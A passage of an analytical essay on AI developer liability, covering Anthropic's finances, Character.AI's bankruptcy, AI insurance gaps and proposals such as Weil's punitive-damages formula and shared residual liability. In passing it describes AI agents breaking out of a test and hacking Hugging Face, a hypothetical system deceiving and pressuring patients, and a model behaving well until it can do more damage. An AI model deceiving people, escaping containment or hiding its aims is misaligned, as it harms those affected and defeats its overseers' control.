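The last column adds the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September to the $107.3 billion it raised in November. This total is closer than the market value to what victims could collect quickly, because a share price is an estimate of future profits, and investors would lower it within minutes of learning that the company's model had done $5 trillion of damage. Victims might still get more than the cash, because a bankruptcy court can give creditors ownership of a company that is worth keeping in business.

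Injured people would have to share the company's assets with its other creditors. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A bankrupt company can get out of many such contracts, and suppliers can resell the unused computing power, but they would claim any remaining losses. Dario Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to borrow at some point. Lenders who take collateral get it, or its value, before injured people receive anything.

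Limited liability would also prevent victims from recovering the remaining trillions from shareholders. Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but as shareholders they would owe victims nothing.

### Character.AI and the families it owes

Little of a company's valuation may be left when claimants arrive, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Investors valued the chatbot company at $1 billion in 2023, the same amount that the developer in the example owned. Its parent, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the parent put both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million.

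At the start of December, the company announced plans to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to sell Disney a licence to its technology for $20 million (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Together the two sales would raise less than 5% of its 2023 valuation. A judge still had to approve them, and on 3 December the state attorneys general opposing the sales asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

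Character.AI and Google agreed in January to settle several lawsuits, including Megan Garcia's. In October the German site F-NEWS, relaying Reuters, reported in *Character.AI ist insolvent* that five settlements with families were neither final nor paid. Because the company is bankrupt, the families may have to wait with its other creditors. The company also hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve investigations by American states and foreign regulators, and any penalties could come out of the same money.

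Much of what had made the company valuable was never available to the families. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. By the time of the bankruptcy, 66 of the company's 86 employees had moved to Disney, which expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is about four times what the two sales would bring in. Attorneys general argued that the hiring had made the company less attractive to other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but deferred a decision on the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

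Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on computing power and staff, so lawsuits were not the only cause of its bankruptcy, and it might have failed without them. The families also have a second defendant, Google, and the bankruptcy does not automatically end their claims against it. But a company can cause more harm than it can pay for without causing a catastrophe. A start-up can reach millions of teenagers while it is still losing money, and its most valuable employees can leave before its creditors are paid.

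### What insurers will cover

Insurance can allow a company to pay claims larger than its own assets. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That would pay for 3% of the $10 billion accident. Insurers feared enormous jury awards against young technology companies. OpenAI was considering insuring itself with money from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, and Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. Self-insurance ensures that cash is available when a claim arrives, but it doesn't increase the total a company can pay.

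Anthropic is much richer now, but its position on insurance looks similar. In its October 2026 prospectus, it warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It calls the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving" and says that some cover may be unavailable at a reasonable price, or at all (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings to protect the company from its own investors, so the warning alone would prove little, but it fits what insurers had already done. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that Anthropic has agreed to some indemnities with no upper limit.

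Insurers are also withdrawing cover from businesses that use AI. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This can push costs back to the developer. In the earlier example, the software firm whose assistant recommended a dangerous dose had promised to cover the developer's $5 million in damages but had only $1 million. An insurer might have paid the other $4 million, but not if the firm's policy excluded generative AI.

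Exclusions can be hard to apply because it may be impossible to prove that AI played a part in a particular cyberattack, as Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) points out. Some insurers now sell policies written for AI, but some of these cover only a named model used for a named purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Neither kind of policy would probably cover an unreleased agent that broke out of a test and did something its developer could not explain.

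The market for AI insurance may mature as the market for cyber insurance did, since the two began in much the same way. Insurers first paid for cyberattacks under old policies, then excluded the risk, and later sold dedicated insurance for it. Ordinary AI failures could follow this path because they will produce the records of past claims that insurers need. Covering the largest losses is likely to be harder. An insurer can pay for house fires because only a few of its customers have one in any year, whereas a flaw in a widely used model could hit thousands of customers on the same day.

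Insurers can influence drivers by threatening to refuse cover because most American states forbid driving uninsured. A developer that cannot get full cover can carry on without it, and then no insurer has a reason to inspect its tests. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that it can lead insured parties to take less care when insurers cannot observe their precautions.

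### What the fear of ruin can do

For the richest developers, the second premise holds well beyond injuries to single users. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina. A company worth $1.5 trillion that expected to lose in court would treat the $10 billion test as the theory recommends. Rising valuations also mean that developers can now pay for some very large harms they previously could not. On paper, Anthropic could cover a $1 trillion loss today, but not at Ball's valuation.

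A defender of private incentives can argue that the fear of ruin is enough to make a company guard against a loss greater than everything it owns. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and a catastrophe could take nearly all of it. A company that stands to lose $800 billion has an enormous incentive to avoid the $5 trillion attack, and one that stands to lose $2 trillion has more. Ball understates this incentive when he describes it as small. A precaution that lowers the probability of the attack by a tenth of a percentage point saves society an expected $5 billion, but it was worth at most $800 million to Anthropic at Ball's valuation and would be worth at most $2 billion at the price of the first trade.

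The company still has no financial reason to take some worthwhile precautions. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would cut the damage from the attack from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, without making the attack any less likely. Society would value the system highly, but a company worth $2 trillion would be ruined either way, so it gains nothing by paying for it.

A higher valuation also does little to encourage precautions whose cost rises with the company's value, and delaying a new model is probably one of them. Suppose a delay costs a developer 1% of its value and lowers the probability of the $5 trillion attack by half a percentage point. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the delay costs $20 billion and saves society an expected $25 billion, so it is worth doing. But the company saves only half a percent of its own value, or $10 billion, so it has no reason to wait. That is true at any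 valuation below $5 trillion, because the delay always costs the company 1% of its value and saves it half a percent. By contrast, the cost of isolating a test properly does not grow with the share price, so a richer company does have more reason to take that precaution.

After a $5 trillion attack, customers might leave and the government might close the company before any court reached a verdict. If so, managers already have reason to fear losing the company, and the threat of lawsuits adds almost nothing to that fear. Fear of ruin may be a reason to trust the managers, but it is a different reason from the liability that David Sacks and Scott Bessent invoked.

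After some losses, such as human extinction or the collapse of the legal system, no court could enforce compensation. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. A risk is uninsurable in this sense when no insurer could cover the harm and no court could fully compensate the victims. Making the developer richer does not help, since even a company with $50 trillion would pay nothing after human extinction.

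Executives have the strongest personal reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, because they and their families would die too. Gabriel Weil accepted this in the AXRP interview, but replied that people do not weigh their own deaths as heavily as they should weigh the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of future generations. An executive might accept a small risk of death in return for great wealth or the chance to cure diseases, as people in dangerous jobs do for much less. Everyone else would bear the same risk without having agreed to it, and most would receive a far smaller share of the reward.

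## Proposals to make developers answer for catastrophic risk

Liability gives a developer only a weak incentive to prevent losses it could never pay for. To strengthen it, legal scholars have proposed that developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens, share the debts of a bankrupt rival, buy compulsory insurance, or keep safety records that a court could later examine.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

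Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for uninsurable risks through punitive damages, which a court makes a defendant pay on top of compensation, to punish or deter.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and some of them become ill. Ordinary compensation would cover their illnesses. But a system that deceives patients might have done something far worse, and the developer could not have been sure that it wouldn't when releasing it. Weil would make the developer pay for that larger risk too, because no court could collect damages after the larger disaster.

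He sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each patient would receive punitive damages *S*, where

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. *CP* is the patient's compensation, and *CT* is all the payable harm the developer could expect the system to cause. *EP* measures how far precautions against this patient's injury would also have reduced the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they lower that risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average of this measure over all the payable harms.

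Suppose the system had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so those deaths count as $10 trillion and *N* is $1 billion. Suppose also that the developer expected $100 million of payable injuries, half from deception and half from ordinary mistakes such as misread blood tests. Precautions against deception score 1 and those against misread tests score 0.2, so the average score is 0.6.

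| Cause of a patient's $2m injury | *CP* ÷ *CT* | *EP* ÷ *EA* | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by the system | 2% | 1 ÷ 0.6 | $33.3m |
| A misread blood test | 2% | 0.2 ÷ 0.6 | $6.7m |

With 25 patients in each group, the punitive damages total $1 billion, equal to *N*. Including compensation, the developer pays $1.1 billion, which is all the harm it could have expected to cause. It would therefore gain from precautions that ordinary liability gives it no reason to take. For example, an emergency shutdown system that halved the deaths in a disaster would halve *N* and save the developer $500 million.

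Much depends on *N*, which nobody knows how to measure well. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, at $10 million each, the expected loss is $80 billion for a one in a million chance of human extinction and $80 million for a one in a billion chance. Two experts could easily disagree by that factor of a thousand about a single system.

Weil told AXRP that a jury would hear experts on both sides and decide how risky a reasonable developer should have thought the system was. It would not have to estimate how likely AI in general is to destroy humanity. The experts could use safety tests to estimate whether the system was able to cause a particular disaster, and how likely it was to do so if able. Adding up the risks of the disasters they tested for would give a minimum figure for *N*. Juries already put numbers on pain and suffering, and Weil argues that rough estimates are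 good enough as long as they are not too high or too low on average.

Rough estimates would be good enough if developers could pay any award, because the errors would cancel out. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $2 billion. A developer with $1 billion expects to pay only $500 million. Weil also argues that regulators need even more knowledge than juries, because they must know what to do about a risk as well as how large it is. That is true of some rules, but an official can require a developer to isolate its tests without knowing whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in a billion.

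Fixed rules could make damage awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a formula that would multiply damages according to how many of a list of warning signs an incident showed. Weil considers this formula arbitrary and notes that several of the signs can be present to varying degrees. But he would welcome a legislature enacting a better formula if researchers found one whose inputs a jury could estimate.

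American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far they can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. The deceived patient in the example would receive almost 17 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and most of *N* is a risk to such people.

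Weil does not expect judges to make these changes. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, and courts have not followed them. State legislatures could abolish the malice requirement by statute, and Weil thinks a clear statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court, because companies would know in advance what they might owe. That would address the complaint that the awards were unpredictable, but perhaps not that they were too large.

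A developer might also fix the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of disaster. Weil worries about this, and his formula partly guards against it. If the developer in the example fixed the misread blood tests, *CT* would fall by half but *N* would hardly change, so the remaining patients would share nearly the same punitive damages. But if it prevented every injury it could be sued for, it would pay nothing, even if the risk of disaster was as high as before.

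There may also be no warning incident. A system with narrow aims might reveal itself by deceiving patients, while a more capable one might behave well until it could do much more damage. Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that his proposal depends on how many warning incidents come before each disaster. With 1,000 per disaster, punitive damages can account for a disaster 1,000 times as large as the most a developer or its insurer can pay, but with ten, only one ten times as large. Weil puts the largest insurance policies at about $10 billion, so accounting for the $5 trillion cyberattack in Dean Ball's example would take 500 warning incidents with payable damages per attack. If Anthropic could pay out its roughly $239 billion in cash, 21 would be enough.

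Weil replies that the warnings don't have to happen, as long as developers expect them. If warnings prove unlikely, he would consider requiring official approval, as governments do for medicines. He rejects a tax on risky models because nobody can measure each model's danger in advance, and a tax on model size would charge careful and careless developers alike.

The proposal works best when a disaster is very unlikely and a warning is nearly certain, and worst when the danger is greatest. A 1% chance of extinction would make *N* $800 trillion, which no developer could pay. The proposal also depends on victims being willing to sue. In the July breach, agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which is close to a textbook warning incident, but the company chose not to sue. Large punitive damages would give the next victim a stronger reason to go to court, though a victim that does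 business with AI developers might still decline.

An economic model by Chen partly supports Weil's approach. In the model, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can stop them from giving AI products too much autonomy. This can benefit society even if it discourages some research. But when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability alone cannot produce the best result, and regulating those risks can do better.

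### Making rivals pay the remainder

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula based on measures such as their computing power and AI revenue. The arrangement is similar to American insurance guaranty associations, through which the other insurers in a state pay many of the claims of a failed insurer's customers.

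In the earlier example, a developer with $1 billion is about to run a test that could do $10 billion of damage. On its own, it spends nothing on safety and accepts a 10% chance of an accident. Under Friedman's proposal, its rivals would owe the $9 billion it could not pay. Spending $200 million on safety would cut the chance of an accident to 3% and save its rivals an expected $630 million. The precautions would cost the developer $130 million more than they would save it, so its rivals could pay it to take them and still be far better off. They could also refuse to do business with it or insist on inspecting its tests.

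This is why Friedman expects rivals to monitor each other. They understand the technology better than officials do and could act before a legislature had written a rule. They would also have more reason to share safety tools. A developer that invents a better way to control AI agents currently gains little by giving it to competitors, but would gain more if it might have to pay for their accidents.

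Each rival might still leave the monitoring to the others. Suppose four rivals would pay 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remainder. The largest would save an expected $252 million if the developer took the precautions, so it would gain even if it paid the full $200 million itself. The smallest would save only $63 million and might wait for another rival to act. Free-riding is less of a problem with a few frontier developers than it would be with hundreds, but it could still delay action if no rival had a large share.

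Monitoring also requires access, and OpenAI would be reluctant to let Google inspect its unreleased models. Google would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate any fault it found. An independent inspector working for the whole group could protect trade secrets better. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman compares this kind of cooperation to the mutual insurance companies that large American law firms own together although they compete for clients. A mutual owned by AI developers could charge careless members higher premiums and offer extra cover to those that adopt stricter precautions.

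Agreements between rival developers to restrain dangerous projects could also restrain competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, identifies three antitrust concerns when AI developers cooperate on safety: they might restrict output, divide up markets or exchange sensitive information. An agreement to delay the next generation of models could both reduce risk and raise prices, and a judge would struggle to tell which was the purpose. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the ordinary antitrust test, in which a court weighs their benefits against the harm to competition, but he suggests an express exemption to remove doubt. The exemption should cover particular activities, such as sharing safety tests, because a general one would invite collusion.

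Sharing losses can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the cost. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can before its rivals pay anything. He would allow exceptions, because bankruptcy might destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery or send its staff and technology to a less careful owner. In those cases, the rivals' payments could be loans that the responsible developer had to repay. Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists, since a developer that cannot pay leaves the public with the loss. Under his proposal, the loss would fall instead on rivals, who are better able to object beforehand.

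That reply is convincing for the $10 billion accident, because the rivals could probably pay, but less so for a $5 trillion attack, which would lower every AI company's value just as victims tried to collect. Rivals would also owe nothing unless a court first held the responsible developer liable, so they would have little reason to worry about each other's accidents if plaintiffs usually lose.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear example

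The American nuclear industry combines insurance with shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed the Act in 1957, partly because utilities and reactor suppliers would not build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability. Speakers at the October congressional panel that Keith covered discussed using this system as a model for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) lists how much money is available after an accident at a large commercial reactor.

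| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Shared payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, $158.0 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Losses above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. After a severe release of radiation, they must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. In return, the law limits what the industry has to pay.

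After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, private insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has reached the shared layer. The three-reactor Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the Act a subsidy because operators do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

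The amounts used for nuclear liability would be far too low for the richest AI developers. The full $16.3 billion is less than a tenth of Anthropic's cash, so capping Anthropic's liability at that amount could leave victims with less than they could collect today.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a different limit. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly and solely liable for catastrophes, and the law would require insurance up to a cap well above what the developer could pay. Such a cap can increase what victims receive, because without insurance they could collect only what the developer owned. It also gives insurers a known maximum loss, without which they might refuse to sell the policy.

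The level of the cap can affect whether a developer runs a test. If the developer with $1 billion had to buy $10 billion of cover, safety and the premium would cost $500 million, more than the test is worth to it, so it would cancel or postpone the test. With a $4 billion cap, it would spend $50 million on safety and $240 million on the premium, and run the test. The lower cap would still provide money for victims, but it would leave the chance of an accident at 6%.

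Weil objects to nuclear-style liability caps for a related reason. He argues that they make sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, and that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced AI safe. He would instead have a regulator estimate the worst harm a system could do and require the developer to carry that much insurance before releasing it. The developer could release the system only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. This would give a more cautious insurer a say in the decision when the developer's executives thought the danger was imaginary.

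Such a system would work only if insurers did more than estimate the odds of a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a dedicated insurer could do more. The government would require the leading developers to obtain catastrophe cover from a single body, perhaps a mutual they owned or a joint organisation of insurance companies. Because the insurer would have only a few customers, each able to cause an enormous loss, it would have to study how accidents might happen and require precautions, rather than wait for claims and then adjust its prices. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do. Premiums would be high, but according to the paper the largest developers could probably afford them.

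Existing insurers, however, have mostly excluded AI risks from their policies. The panel's experts thought the risk would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and several developers' systems may share a weakness. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and customers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". A general insurer asked to cover catastrophes therefore has good reason to charge a very high premium or refuse.

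If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban the activity. That might be the right result for a badly isolated test of hacking agents. But a government facing the loss of its leading developers would be under pressure to lower the requirement or insure them itself, and a cheap public guarantee would bring back the moral hazard. The nuclear industry has never had to rely on insurers for safety, because federal regulators license and inspect its plants.

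### Safety records that a court can examine

Shared liability and insurance both depend on someone proving that a developer was liable. Under negligence law, that usually means showing what precautions the developer took, so some scholars would require developers to keep detailed records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, want developers to record which abilities they expect before training a model, which unexpected ones they find during training, and how they weigh risks against other goals. Each major release would come with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

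Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo, so the industry's custom was no defence. A court could similarly look to the risk management guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, when deciding whether an AI developer had been careless. The agency suggests having a plan to halt development of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Many developers did not appear to have such a plan when Kierans and colleagues wrote.

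They go too far in suggesting that a developer without such a plan is already in breach of its duty of care. Weil explains that failing to follow official guidelines is evidence of negligence but is not conclusive, whereas breaking a binding safety regulation can count as negligence automatically. A plaintiff must also show that the missing plan would have prevented the injury. If an agent escaped within minutes during a test that everyone thought was routine, a plan for halting dangerous projects might have made no difference.

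A binding duty to keep records would also weaken developers' incentive to avoid creating evidence against themselves. If the law required every developer to investigate and let courts treat missing records as a sign of carelessness, staying ignorant would no longer be legally safer. The European Commission's similar 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and presume carelessness if it refused, although the company could have challenged that presumption. The Commission abandoned the directive in 2025. American plaintiffs can already demand a company's documents once a lawsuit is under way, so in the United States it matters more whether the company wrote anything useful down.

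Developers could respond with paperwork written mainly by lawyers. Kierans and colleagues recognise this danger, citing research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind the formal compliance of Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. They recommend outside audits, as in aviation software, and safety boards with the power to stop a project. They also suggest capping liability for companies that obtain a federal safety certificate. A cap would reward good records, but one set too low would weaken the incentive to do more than the certificate requires.

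Ramakrishnan thinks tort law's incentives are in some respects "actively perverse", and wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate developers before anything goes wrong. Records would be more useful to these investigators than to a jury, because the investigators could still prevent an accident.

### What each proposal needs and what it reaches

| Proposal | Courts would have to | Legislatures would have to | Insurers would have to | Losses it mainly reaches |
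|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen | Remove the malice requirement and set a clear rule | Do nothing new | Uninsurable ones, if payable warnings are common |
| Shared residual liability | Hold the first developer liable and measure the loss | Choose the members, their shares and any antitrust exemption | Do nothing, unless developers want cover for their shares | Ones that would bankrupt a single developer |
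| Compulsory insurance | Decide claims, preferably under strict liability | Set the amount of cover and any cap | Price the risk and inspect developers | Ones up to the required amount |
| Documentation duties | Judge the records and penalise missing ones | Say what developers must record | Do nothing, though records would help them set prices | Ones the developer can already pay for |

Documentation duties would be the easiest of the four to introduce, and they would make the others work better. A jury estimating *N*, a rival checking a developer's tests and an insurer setting a premium would all need to know what the developer had found. But records would not increase what victims can collect. Shared liability and compulsory insurance would, though they are better suited to a $10 billion accident than to a $5 trillion one. Compulsory insurance could also prevent an uninsurable disaster,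 because a developer that was refused cover would have to stop. For that to work, the law would have to apply to internal tests as well as released products.

Only Weil's proposal would charge a developer directly for uninsurable risks, and it would require the most from courts. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would combine it with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main policy instrument, disputing the secondary role that van der Merwe and colleagues give it. The insurance requirement brings their positions closer. Before each new model's release, an official would have to judge how much harm it could do, and a developer without enough cover could not release it. This is very close to the approval process that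 David Sacks hoped liability would make unnecessary.

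## Whether shareholders want the safest course

Increasing liability makes a developer safer only if someone with power over the company acts on the threat. The third of the five premises is that shareholders and directors do so. Jensen Huang named shareholders among the people with something to lose. A disaster would cost them money, but no more than an ordinary business failure would, and they profit if a risky decision succeeds.

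### What a shareholder can win and lose

To use invented figures, suppose shareholders have put $10 billion into a developer that has just trained a powerful model. The developer can release the model now or spend six months testing it. Testing would remove the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, but it would also give a rival time to get ahead. If the disaster happened, the victims would take the developer's $10 billion and bear the other $990 billion themselves.

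| Outcome | Chance if it releases now | Chance if it waits | Shareholders' gain or loss | Loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the market | 30% | 20% | +$100bn | None |
| Fails without harming anyone | 65% | 80% | −$10bn | None |
| Causes a disaster | 5% | 0% | −$10bn | $990bn |

Releasing now is worth an expected $23 billion to the shareholders and waiting is worth $12 billion, so they prefer to release. That choice leaves everyone else with an expected loss of $49.5 billion. If the shareholders had to pay for the whole disaster, releasing now would bring them an expected net loss of $26.5 billion, and they would wait.

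The shareholders also have no financial reason to pay for a precaution that turns a disaster into a harmless commercial failure, because they lose $10 billion either way.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) described the same problem in companies with large debts, whose shareholders can gamble with money that belongs partly to lenders. Lenders know this, so they charge more interest or write limits on risk into the loan contract. The victims of an AI disaster have no contract with the developer and cannot charge it for the risk.

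The possible gains in AI are unusually large. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic raised $141.1 billion in its first six years and effectively told investors that its opportunity was worth $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. One per cent of that is $400 billion a year.

The gamble suits a young company better than a rich one, whose shareholders have more to lose. Shareholders also want protection from smaller failures. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes calls rogue AI a real investment risk, because it could bring legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or a loss of trust among business customers. These are good reasons to isolate a test properly, but they all concern harm to the company itself.

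In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman (1991) proposed that shareholders pay whatever damages the company cannot, each in proportion to their holding. Suppose Anthropic caused a $5 trillion loss and could pay $1 trillion of it. Somebody who had bought 100 shares at the offer price would lose the $8,300 they paid and owe about $22,000 more. This rule would give investors good reason to ask about safety before buying. California had a similar rule until 1931. Today a court would have to pursue millions of shareholders in many countries, and a large investor could shield its other assets by holding its shares through a subsidiary that owned nothing else.

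### Investors who own the whole market

Many large investors own a small part of nearly every listed company. Index funds do so by design, and big pension funds come close. In the 1990s, Robert Monks and Nell Minow called such investors universal owners, and James Hawley and Andrew Williams (2000) developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*. If one company in the portfolio harms the others, a universal owner loses money on its other shares. Madison Condon (2020) applied this to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, arguing that a diversified investor can gain by making an oil company less profitable if this protects the rest of its portfolio.

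Suppose a fund owns 1% of the developer in the example and 1% of every other listed company, and that $600 billion of the disaster's damage would fall on those other companies. The fund's share of the developer's expected gain from releasing now is $230 million, but its share of the expected damage is $300 million, so it expects to lose $70 million if the developer releases the model now and to gain $120 million if the developer waits. The fund would want the developer to wait whenever more than $220 billion of the damage would fall on the other companies.

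The case for caution is stronger if the fund also owns the developer's rivals. If the $100 billion prize would otherwise go to another company in the portfolio, the fund gains nothing if the developer rushes to win it. One company's accident may also hurt its rivals. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

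But a universal owner also benefits when the other companies in its portfolio use AI. In the example, if having the model six months sooner were worth more than $19 billion to those companies, the fund would again prefer an immediate release. Its portfolio also excludes much of what a disaster would destroy. A death costs the fund little unless it affects a company's profits, and damage to homes or public hospitals may not affect share prices.

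Share prices are an especially poor guide to the risk of extinction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that possibility. The same is true of almost any two investments. A high price for a developer's shares therefore does not mean that investors consider extinction unlikely.

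*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, 2019) argues that the people who run diversified funds also have weaker incentives than the people whose money they manage. If the developer waited, the fund in the example would be $190 million better off, but a manager who charged 0.1% a year would earn only an extra $190,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one expert on AI safety. Competing funds with the same shares would benefit equally without spending anything. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Roberto Tallarita, 2023) adds that managers owe duties to each of the many funds they run, so a sacrifice that helps one fund's investors may hurt another's.

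Research on climate change gives the theory some support. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, José Azar and colleagues (2021) found that companies later reduced their emissions more if BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest index fund managers, held larger stakes in them. The study cannot rule out other explanations, such as the managers holding more of companies that were already becoming cleaner.

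Diversified investors have mostly asked companies for information about AI. In December 2023, a proposal for a report on AI and misinformation won about 21% of the vote at Microsoft. Two months later, a proposal at Apple from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, won 37.5%. It asked for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General, both very diversified, backed the Apple proposal. Similar proposals on misinformation at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, each won less than a fifth of the vote in 2024, partly because the founders have extra votes. A proposal for a board committee on AI won about a tenth of the vote at Amazon.

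None of these proposals passed, and none asked a company to delay a model. The votes show that a sizeable minority of investors wanted to know more about the risks, but not whether they would give up any profit to reduce them. Pressing companies harder also became riskier for fund managers in February 2025. Under new guidance from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), large passive investors who pressured management could lose the right to report their holdings on a simpler form. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies.

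Some of the biggest shareholders in AI developers have another reason to favour speed. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If Anthropic trained fewer models, both companies would probably sell it less computing power in the long run.

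### DuPont and C8

The chemical company DuPont is an example of how a respected, well-run company acts when a precaution costs more than it expects to lose in court. For decades, its Washington Works plant in West Virginia used C8, a long-lasting chemical also known as PFOA, to make Teflon. By 1984 the company had found C8 in local drinking water. It considered ways to cut the pollution but decided against them.

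In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) reconstructed that decision from internal documents that emerged in later lawsuits. Based on the documents, they first rejected three explanations: that DuPont was ignorant of the danger, that it was unlucky, and that it was so badly governed that its managers were acting against shareholders' interests.

Shapira and Zingales then compared the cost of preventing the pollution with the legal bill DuPont could have expected for continuing it, allowing for the long delay and the chance of never getting caught. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion, but they concluded that, at reasonable probabilities of detection, polluting was the best choice for the company in 1984. It was a bad choice for society, because prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

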